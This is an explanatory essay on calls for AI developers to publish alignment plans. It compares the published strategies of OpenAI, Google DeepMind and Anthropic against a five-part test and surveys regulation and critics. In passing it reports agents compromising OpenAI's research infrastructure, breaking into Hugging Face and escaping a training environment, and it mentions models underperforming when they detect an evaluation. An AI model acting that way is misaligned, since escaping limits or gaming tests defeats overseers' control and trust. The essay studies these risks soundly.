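# Alignment plans: the demand that AI developers publish how they will align powerful AI

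## What an alignment plan is and why developers are asked for one

Alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check its work. An alignment plan is a developer's published account of how it will do this for systems more capable than humans. The plan also states its assumptions and what the developer will do if those assumptions fail. Since 2022, critics have asked frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to publish such plans. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

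### Supervising a more capable system

Today's chatbots learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. If a chatbot gives wrong advice about a medicine, the company can train the error out of the next version. This works because a pharmacist can readily spot the error and because the damage is usually small by the time somebody notices.

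Neither condition is safe to assume once the system is more capable than its supervisors. Suppose it produces a design for its own successor that no person can fully understand. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so training teaches the system to produce convincing work, whether or not it is correct. Scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, might reduce this problem, but people would then have to trust the AI that helps them.

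Testing also becomes less informative. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) counts a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing" as deception. It defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A company that has lost that ability cannot release a corrected version afterwards, so it has to think about the failure beforehand.

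### The challenge of December 2022

In August 2022 OpenAI published a post describing how it hoped to use AI to help align AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, thought the approach was wrong, but they praised OpenAI for having a plan and making it public, which they considered very important. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their response four months later in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022). They also challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to each come up with a plan, write it down and announce it as the organisation's own.

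Yudkowsky had the impression that the two companies had no plan, not even a secret one. Soares guessed that individuals inside them had various plans, or pieces of plans, but that the organisations had not agreed on any. Bensinger wrote that he hoped Yudkowsky's impression was completely wrong. Nobody at MIRI had shown the companies a draft. When readers objected to this, Bensinger replied that sending drafts is a good option but should not become a requirement, because a requirement would deter people with useful criticisms.

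A plan can be useful even if events don't follow it. Writing one forces a project to state its crucial assumptions concretely and in one place, which makes inconsistencies visible. For example, a safety team might expect six months to study each new model while the product team expects six weeks, and the mismatch could last for years if nobody wrote both numbers down together. When news arrives, people can use the written plan to see which assumption it affects and update the strategies and policies that rest on that assumption. Publishing plans also benefits people outside the project, because researchers can debate them and organisations can compete to have the most sensible one.

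Bensinger allowed a good deal of vagueness. A plan could branch where a company expected to resolve an important uncertainty later. It could also be vague about sensitive parts, for instance where detail would reveal how to build more capable systems, or where readers would reject a good but odd idea because a public document could not argue for it properly. He ruled out plans that amounted to building AGI first and trusting the company to be conscientious once it had it.

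When a reader asked what MIRI's own plan was, Bensinger answered that MIRI did not have one, because none of the research directions it knew of offered significant hope. This was not hypocritical, since MIRI was not building AGI and the argument concerns those who are. But the answer suggests that the people demanding plans doubted whether anybody could yet write one that would work. If so, a company that said it had no plan would also have given an informative answer.

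### A working test

The challenge contains no checklist, but its reasons imply one. A document counts as a plan if it gives

- a goal;
- the steps that lead to it;
- the assumptions on which those steps depend;
- the signs that would show an assumption to be false;
- what the developer will do on seeing them.

This is an interpretation of what Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares asked for, in different words from theirs. They mention the assumptions outright. The goal and the steps follow from their insistence on something more concrete than good intentions. The last two parts come from what they wrote about noticing updates and acting on them, and one early reply to the challenge asked OpenAI for similar things.

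An alignment plan needs a carefully defined goal. The essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem* describes success as avoiding the bad forms of AI takeover, building superintelligent agents, and getting the main benefits of superintelligence, at least partly from those agents. A developer could aim lower and try to avoid the problem by not building such agents. But the essay argues that avoidance has to last, because unless nobody ever builds them, the world will eventually either handle the problem or fail to. Making the next model safe is therefore an incomplete goal for a company that intends to keep developing AI.

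Here is an invented plan that passes. A company wants its current model to do the research needed to align a more capable successor, which the company will then use under human direction. The model will write research reports, and human reviewers will check them with the help of a second model. The company will begin training the successor only when reports they have accepted justify it. The plan assumes that the reviewers can catch serious errors. Each month staff plant 100 known errors in the reports, and if the reviewers miss more than five, the company treats the assumption as false. It then halts work on the successor, publishes the result and does not resume until the reviewers have passed this test three months in a row.

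This may still be a bad plan, because errors planted by staff could be much easier to find than errors a deceptive model would choose to make. But a critic can raise that objection and point to the line it applies to.

This invented statement does not qualify as an alignment plan: "We will advance safety research alongside capabilities, test every model rigorously, and proceed with increasing caution as our systems approach human level, adjusting our approach as we learn." It gives a direction and some activities, but it contains no assumption that could turn out to be false, so nothing the company observes would oblige it to act. The company could also decide later what "adjusting" meant.

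### Agendas, specifications and safety frameworks

Developers publish several other kinds of document that people mistake for alignment plans. A research agenda sets out questions and methods, but even an excellent one may leave open what the company will do if the research goes badly. A specification of model behaviour sets out the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and what it should refuse. A company can write a very good specification without knowing how to make a model follow it.

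An alignment plan most resembles a safety framework, a company policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required when a model reaches them. Both have triggers and responses. A framework's triggers are usually new model capabilities, but an alignment plan should also have triggers for when the company's alignment method stops working. A framework can require strong safeguards at its highest level without anyone knowing how to build them.

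The distinction matters more now that the law requires some developers to publish frameworks. California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through a model's help with weapons, its unsupervised attacks or crimes, or its escape from control.

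The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, cybersecurity and incident response. The tenth topic, which is the closest to alignment, is risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. None of the ten requires a company to explain how it will align a system beyond human ability, and the statute sets no standard for how good the answers must be. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage these risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require. It adds that California has yet to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better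 AI. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

The EU's Code goes further. It is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms it as an adequate way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Set against the five parts of a plan, the two texts compare like this:

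| Part of a plan | SB 53 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Manage catastrophic risk from frontier models | Keep each model's systemic risks, including loss of control, acceptable |
| Steps | Mitigations linked to capability thresholds | Mitigations for each risk tier, at least one of them not yet reached; techniques and new safeguards intended for the next six months |
| Assumptions | No explicit duty | Assumptions behind forecasts of when models will pass the next tier, and about how people will use the model |
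| Signs of failure | Criteria that trigger an update of the framework | Foreseeable conditions under which the case for acceptable risk would no longer hold |
| Response | Process for handling critical incidents | No further development, release or use until risks are acceptable |
| Who reads it | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk |

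A signatory that filled in the right-hand column candidly would have written something quite like an alignment plan for its next model. But the plan would cover only about six months, and the public might see little of it, because Samwald and colleagues allow companies to remove sensitive commercial information even from the summary. Neither text requires anyone to publish a plan for aligning systems that exceed human ability.

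California may tighten its rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November 2026 for baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. If these proposals became law, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, so they would need a plan for at least one kind of failure.

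### Alternatives to a single plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, prefers to think of a playbook. To Karnofsky the word "plan" suggests that failure is the default and that success requires hitting several targets in a row, as in starting a company. Karnofsky does not think AI risk is like that, and sees a non-trivial chance of avoiding takeover even if the effort devoted to the problem barely grows. What is useful in that case is a set of moves that each improve the odds, a little if they go a little well and a lot if they go very well. Karnofsky's four are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. (Karnofsky disclosed being married to Anthropic's president.)

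Much of the disagreement with MIRI is about how likely humanity is to survive if nothing special is done. If the chance is fair, separate improvements add to it, and nobody needs to combine them into a single plan. If there is almost no chance, even many partial improvements may never be enough. A playbook is also more useful to a funder or researcher choosing where to help than to a company, which has to decide whether to train the next model. A list of helpful moves does not specify what observation should make the company stop.

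*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* supports having a plan but objects to the usual kind, which relies on a single route. The essay lists eight conditions on which the approach Google published in April 2025 depends, and argues that the approach fails if any one of them does. If the eight conditions were independent and each 90% likely, there would be only a 43% chance that all of them held. Two separate routes with those odds would give a 68% chance that at least one works, provided they did not share conditions. In practice they probably would share some, such as having enough time. The essay credits Google with building alternatives into one step, which works if the first AI researchers can be aligned, if their misalignment is easy to spot, or if they do not need to be aligned.

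Ryan Greenblatt (2025) argues in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* that the right plan depends on how much political and company will exists. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and gives about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on the problem, then makes a quick and possibly shoddy handoff, in which humans pass significant decision-making power to AI systems. Plan D leaves the work to a small team with limited computing power inside a mostly uninterested company. In Plan E, almost nobody does the work, and the priority is to create the missing will. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

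Those figures are one researcher's judgement, and their exact values matter less than the differences between them. If Greenblatt is even roughly right, much of the risk depends on things no company can settle in a document about its own research. A company could still meet the 2022 challenge, which allowed plans to branch for different circumstances. It could publish what it would do with ten years, with six months and with none, and say which it expects. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* does part of this for Plan C by stating at the start that it assumes a responsible company is in the lead and that its leaders will accept very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Readers can then judge whether any existing company fits that description.

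In *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* (2023), Peter Barnett raised the prior question of why companies are building AGI at all. Three of the big companies say that misaligned AI could threaten humanity, and they keep trying to build AGI without knowing how to make it safe. Barnett accepted that some circumstances would make this more reasonable, such as a less careful rival, competition from China, or a need to experiment on large models before larger ones arrive. Barnett asked the companies to say which circumstances they have in mind, say that they would otherwise stop, and name "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make them strongly consider stopping. These requests apply the last two parts of the test to the decision to build AGI.

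One reader pointed out that OpenAI had already explained why it was building AGI, though not what would make it stop, and doubted that the companies really wished they did not have to build it. Another worried that a company that officially gave its own product a 10% chance of killing a billion people might lose customers and attract regulators, while a competitor that dismissed the subject would avoid both. A third disagreed, recalling that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of the technology ending human civilisation at around 25%. The reader knew of no significant loss of business as a result.

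## What developers say their plan is

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published an account of how they hope to align more capable systems. All three companies argue that nobody can specify in advance how to align a system that does not exist, because its failures will depend on training methods that nobody has tried. They conclude that a detailed plan written today would mostly guard against the wrong failures, and that the responsible course is to align each generation of models as well as possible, find out what breaks, and use the models that turn out well to help align the next.

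An episode at OpenAI in 2026 supports this. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried a model built for long-running tasks and saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and added monitoring before it restored limited access. A plan from 2022 could hardly have listed those failures. But the method worked because staff noticed the failures in time to withdraw the model. On 20 July, the day that account appeared, OpenAI also shut down a service it used for training because agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

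### OpenAI's three pillars

OpenAI's August 2022 post *Our approach to alignment research* prompted MIRI's challenge. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, wrote it with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They described three pillars, with the second and third each making up for the limits of the one before.

OpenAI began with RLHF, which it had used to turn GPT-3, its main language model at the time, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. People preferred InstructGPT to an ordinary language model 100 times larger. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. In 2022 this was good evidence that a fairly small effort could make a model much better at doing what people wanted, though weak evidence about systems beyond human ability. OpenAI called InstructGPT "quite far from fully aligned" and did not expect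 RLHF to be enough for AGI. Some customers also found its answers less creative, which OpenAI had not noticed when it ran the model on public benchmarks.

The second pillar is a form of scalable oversight, meant for tasks such as finding every flaw in a large body of code. OpenAI's main method was recursive reward modelling. People train a helper model on tasks they can judge, then use its help to judge and train a model on harder tasks. For example, a person who has not read a book can assess a summary of it with the help of AI-written summaries of each chapter.

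OpenAI's best evidence for this pillar came from a model that wrote criticisms of its own summaries. People who were shown these criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The gain held even for summaries by other people that were wrong but looked plausible, which is encouraging because a model might also try to mislead its judges. However, we can't tell from a 50% increase how many flaws people still missed, and a reviewer of safety research would need to know that.

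The third pillar is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research needed to align their successors. The developers knew of no solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one would probably be very difficult. They aimed instead to build a system that makes faster and better progress on alignment than people do. Such a system would need only human-level ability in the relevant subjects, and they expected it to be easier to align than a general-purpose or far more intelligent one. Over time it would take on almost all the intellectual work, while human researchers reviewed the results.

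This plan depends on the authors' stated premise that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help. If that is true, a few hundred people could direct a very large amount of research. Otherwise, they would be approving work they could not assess and using it to build the next system.

The post also listed limitations of its plan. It said the plan gave too little weight to robustness and to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. AI assistance could amplify small biases in the assistant. If AI progress came in jumps, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not carry over, and the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal. Most seriously, the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. OpenAI would then have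 to solve the alignment problem before AI could help with it. The post did not say how OpenAI would find out whether this was so, or what it would do instead.

### Leike's defence

In December 2022 Leike gave five reasons for confidence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. First, AI was developing through language models, which learn a great deal about human values from text. Second, Leike expected these models to become good enough to do useful alignment research. Third, early results such as InstructGPT had gone better than many people had feared. Fourth, the goal was modest, since it required only a system good enough to outdo today's researchers. Fifth, OpenAI could measure its techniques and improve them step by step.

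Leike's remaining reason was that evaluating work is easier than producing it, which he treated as a general principle. Comparing two smartphones is easier than building a better one, and reviewing a scientific paper takes much less time than doing the research, even though reviewers often disagree. Leike repeated the point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and thought the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

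These examples make the premise plausible for ordinary work, but they are less helpful for the case that matters most, since a shopper can compare two screens in a minute but won't discover that a battery will fail in its third year. Leike accepted that the premise has limits. When a reader asked about the philosophical questions that alignment may raise, Leike was less optimistic about help from AI, because a persuasive AI-written manifesto could be very hard to refute. But Leike doubted that preventing the worst failures would require solving many new philosophical problems.

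### The premise of gradual progress

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, puts more weight on learning from release. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It cautiously treated each model as practice for that moment, so it at first withheld GPT-2 over fears of misuse. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It reasoned that releasing models helps safety, because a company learns how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use.

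On the page, OpenAI comes close to rejecting the kind of plan MIRI asked for, writing that it moves forward in small steps "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states". Its principles include stacking several safeguards so that all of them would have to fail at once, and looking for methods that work better as models improve. Its central assumption is that people can use increased intelligence to align superintelligence. OpenAI believes this but says "it's not yet proven", and that evidence from more capable models could change its approach, without specifying what that evidence would be. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might restrict the model to trusted users, or release tools the model had made and keep the model itself private.

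Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) is much longer and more explicit. It concerns AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it argues for five assumptions:

- today's methods of building AI will continue to dominate;
- AI ability will not stop at the human level;
- the timing is uncertain, and such systems could plausibly arrive by 2030;
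- AI may speed up its own development;
- progress will have no large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into it.

DeepMind proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, using scalable oversight much like OpenAI's second pillar. The second is meant to limit harm if that training may have failed. The company would restrict the model's access and monitor what it does, as it would with an employee it does not trust. This is an important addition to the 2022 strategy, which contained little about how to use a model whose alignment was in doubt. DeepMind also expects to use AI for safety research. The fifth assumption matters most here because, if it holds, the company can test its methods on weaker systems and correct them before stronger ones arrive.

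### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) starts from uncertainty about how hard alignment is. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as RLHF are largely sufficient. In an intermediate scenario, alignment is possible but requires a large scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic planned a portfolio of research, including interpretability and scalable oversight, that would be useful in all three scenarios and would help show which one is true.

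Unlike OpenAI's 2022 post, this document includes a plan for failure. If the evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would present it to the world and call for a collective effort to prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic warned that such evidence might appear suddenly and be hard to recognise, and said it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had good reason to think otherwise. It did not say what findings would be enough to support either conclusion.

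Leike, by then at Anthropic, published a more recent and more specific account, *Alignment is not solved*, in January 2026. It appeared on a personal blog, so it shows a senior researcher's thinking and does not commit the company. The strategy, which was the third pillar of the 2022 plan, is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as people are and that they trust to do it well. Leike writes, "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly". He argues that if humans could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too, and that people would be able to read and understand its work because they are experts in alignment research.

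Leike bases his optimism on tests in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models did much better on these tests in November 2025 than in May, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of harmful behaviour in Anthropic's models. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, but Leike's best guess was that this explained only a small part of the improvement.

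Leike called this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models write. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard tasks with no clear right answer and had made little progress, without really knowing why. Automated alignment research is one of those tasks. Leike replied that researchers can measure progress in several parts of the field, and that AI can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results. A reader objected that replication helps less if the same model or closely related models do all the work, because they may make the same mistakes.

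*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, also says that most current models are pretty well aligned. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models have been better aligned, but that the improvement is too small given the higher stakes.

### Pauses and limits at OpenAI

As of September 2026, OpenAI expected to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The researcher could also work on safety and alignment. Building it could lead to recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI said it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to a fully automated and aligned version. The company promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard.

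OpenAI had already done something like this. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra, which showed early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Astra's share of the computing power in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed, so restricting one model may barely slow research overall.

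The newest proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, appeared on 30 November 2026. In it, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI also described pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment.

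The two executives gave a reason that goes beyond the 2022 strategy. They said that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If so, good alignment research would not be enough, and developers would also need a limit on how capable AI becomes.

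OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity can indicate how capable a model is but not whether it is aligned, so the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Losing that ability would be a real sign of failure, and the earlier documents have nothing as direct. But Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not.

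Measured against the five-part test, the documents compare as follows:

| Document | Goal | Steps | Assumptions | Signs of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Broad | Principles | Yes | No | Partly: restricted use or release |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, five | Partly: monitoring and testing | Partly: controls on a misaligned model |
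| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes | Research areas | Yes, three scenarios | No | Yes, in the pessimistic scenario |
| Leike, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: automated tests | Partly: ways around weak judgement |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No threshold | Yes: slow or stop |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: loss of monitoring | Partly: no enforcement |

The column on signs of failure is the weakest, partly because, as the developers argue, a company cannot list the symptoms of a problem it has not met. But OpenAI could have tested its premise about evaluation in 2022 with planted errors, like the company in the invented plan, and said in advance what result would make it abandon the premise.

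### How far the third pillar has come

In 2022 OpenAI's models were not good enough to be useful research assistants, and the company did not know when they would be. That has changed quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The estimated rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

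This is strong evidence that AI can now do a substantial part of the work in an AI laboratory. But the estimates depend on which tasks staff choose to hand over. The rate could rise because staff have learned what agents are good at, or lag behind real progress because they have begun to hand over harder work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the independent evaluator METR, finds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

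Some of the progress should carry over to alignment, because much alignment research consists of writing code, running experiments and reading results. Leike reported in January that Anthropic's model Claude already wrote almost all of the company's research code. People still make most of the decisions. In OpenAI's September data, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

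The September analysis is weaker evidence for the premise about evaluation. OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is sensible for measuring coding, where a program usually either works or fails. But in alignment research the uncertain cases include the most important ones, such as an argument that a new model is safe to train. A high success rate on tasks with clear outcomes doesn't show that reviewers can spot a bad safety argument.

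The agents that speed up alignment research also help make models more capable, and OpenAI wrote that it could not assume safety work would keep pace. If automation doubled the speed of both, each new model would arrive in half the time, and researchers would have done no more alignment work before it arrived than they would have without automation. A success rate for research tasks as a whole cannot show whether agents are speeding up alignment work or capabilities work more.

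## The case that these documents are not plans

### A plan to find a plan

A reader who spent about two hours on OpenAI's 2022 post wrote one of the longest answers to Rob Bensinger's challenge and concluded, "The plan is not a plan at all! It's just a meta-plan." The reader paraphrased OpenAI as saying that it did not know how to solve alignment and proposing, "Let's first build an AI to make us smarter, and then try again."

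On its own this is a weak objection. A government facing a new disease has no vaccine to distribute, but it can still plan to fund several laboratories, set a date for the first trials and order a quarantine if the trials fail. The reader's more useful complaint was that OpenAI had no such fallback. The reply asked the company to make its assumptions explicit, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a system that would check the predictions and force a change of course. OpenAI had made many of its assumptions explicit, but it had not published such predictions or set up such a system.

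For example, OpenAI admitted that the least capable model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous. The reader asked how the company would find out. Without a test, it could keep building stronger models in the hope that the next could help. The reader also asked what would happen while the alignment team used one model for research and colleagues were already building the next. Either OpenAI could hold the next model back, or it was assuming that the current one would do no irreparable harm in the meantime. OpenAI has since shown that it can hold work back, as it did with Astra in August 2026, but the 2022 post described no procedure for doing so.

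In January 2023 another reader published *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.*, named after the management rule that goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. OpenAI had a good reason to leave out a date, since nobody knew when models would be able to do research. Leaving out a measure of progress is harder to defend, because without one nobody could tell whether AI was making better progress on alignment than people.

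Alignment researcher John Wentworth answered the challenge with links to three essays, roughly one for each pillar. He cited *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* in response to RLHF and the general reliance on trial and error. For scalable oversight, he cited *Rant on Problem Factorization*, in which he doubts that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into pieces that are easy to judge. For using AI to align AI, he cited *Godzilla Strategies*, in which he compares the approach to fighting one monster by releasing another.

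Leike thanked the critics in the thread and referred them to the post on his optimism, though he did not expect it to persuade most of them. Later events have supported him on one point. A critic had written that using language models to advance alignment research was "not going to work" because they were bad at mathematics and long chains of reasoning, and that they might inspire a researcher only in the way a walk or a shower might. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026, major breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning were convincing insiders that superintelligence was imminent. AI can now do real research, but it is still unclear whether it can do alignment research that people are right to trust.

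### The same tools speed up capabilities

The long reply argued that, because the same assistants could also do capabilities research, OpenAI's plan needed one of three things to be true: the assistants were useful only for alignment, OpenAI could stop people using them for anything else, or there was enough time even if everybody used them. Its author believed none of these, and added that with enough time people could solve alignment without assistants.

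Another reader objected that the world might be on course to solve alignment slightly too late, in which case a moderate shift in the balance of research would be enough. The reader added that a safety-conscious company with a lead might devote far more of its effort to alignment just before AGI than it does now. The critic accepted the correction and restated the argument in terms of how much the assistants speed up each kind of research and how well a company can keep them out of capabilities work.

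In OpenAI's defence, one participant suggested that AI assistants would exist whatever its alignment team did, so the team could either use them or fall behind when others automated their research. The critic agreed that the team should use any assistants that exist, but thought it would be better to do nothing if the assistants worked poorly, the team had to improve them, and those improvements then leaked into capabilities work.

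METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the speed-up in capabilities. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, from an index of benchmarks, was 1.9 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that this implies about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

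*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. But the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid sharing information that could speed up other developers' work.

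The critics' argument depends on how much AI speeds up alignment research relative to capabilities research, but nobody has published a comparable figure for alignment research. Suppose AI makes alignment research 1.3 times as fast. If it makes capabilities research 1.9 times as fast, each step in capability now comes with about 68% as much alignment work as before (1.3 divided by 1.9). If the right figure for capabilities is 1.4, it comes with about 93%, only a small drop. Developers can improve the ratio by giving alignment researchers more agents and computing power. However, AI helps most with well-specified tasks, and a larger share of alignment research than of capabilities research may be hard to specify.

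A company may also notice the acceleration late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In its 2025 page, OpenAI defends trial and error on the premise that progress is continuous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded that year in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He called most of the page very good given its assumptions and urged other companies to write their own, but he disputed three of those assumptions: that AI will remain a mere tool, that ordinary economic life will survive, and that progress will bring no abrupt changes.

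Mowshowitz thinks there have already been several abrupt changes, and expects the most important one to come when safety methods stop working. Greater capability could make those methods fail just as it makes failure most dangerous. He still supports releasing today's models with proper precautions, as long as a company uses what it learns partly to decide when to stop. OpenAI attributes its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief in a single AGI moment. Mowshowitz replies that nobody knew at the time what the model would do. People wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, but releasing it in stages let the company find out while it could still switch the model off.

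MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives its author's views and not necessarily MIRI's, objects even if progress is continuous. A trend can be perfectly predictable and still too fast to manage. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, and the response takes this to mean centuries of change in a few years. (OpenAI wrote that the change would start within a few years, not how long it would take.)

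The response's main argument compares the capability an AI needs to solve alignment with the capability it needs to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows where either threshold is or how far apart they are. If the threshold for catastrophe is lower, a company working towards an automated alignment researcher will build a dangerous system before a useful one. The response concludes that the burden of proof is on OpenAI rather than its critics, and that OpenAI should stop racing to build superintelligence until it shows that this will not happen.

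The response is less convincing when it accuses OpenAI of forgetting its own warnings. OpenAI's page cites the 2022 finding that AI-written criticisms help people notice flaws, and the response points out that a year later the company said its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. But that warning was about people supervising AI unaided, which is the problem the criticisms are meant to reduce. The response's point about containment is stronger, because the page relies on remote monitoring, secure containment and fail-safes, yet in 2015 Altman doubted that isolated computers and human checkpoints would stop anything except accidents.

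Mowshowitz's demands on OpenAI therefore differ from those in the MIRI response. When OpenAI withdrew its long-running model in 2026, it did roughly what Mowshowitz asks, because it used limited access to learn that it should stop. That doesn't answer the objection in the MIRI response, since a failure that staff could reverse is weak evidence about failures in a model that could stop staff from reversing them. Mowshowitz also sees a danger that would remain even if alignment worked perfectly. Competition would push people to give AI more and more authority, because a company that keeps a person in the loop after they stop contributing will lose to one that doesn't.

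### The dispute over handoff

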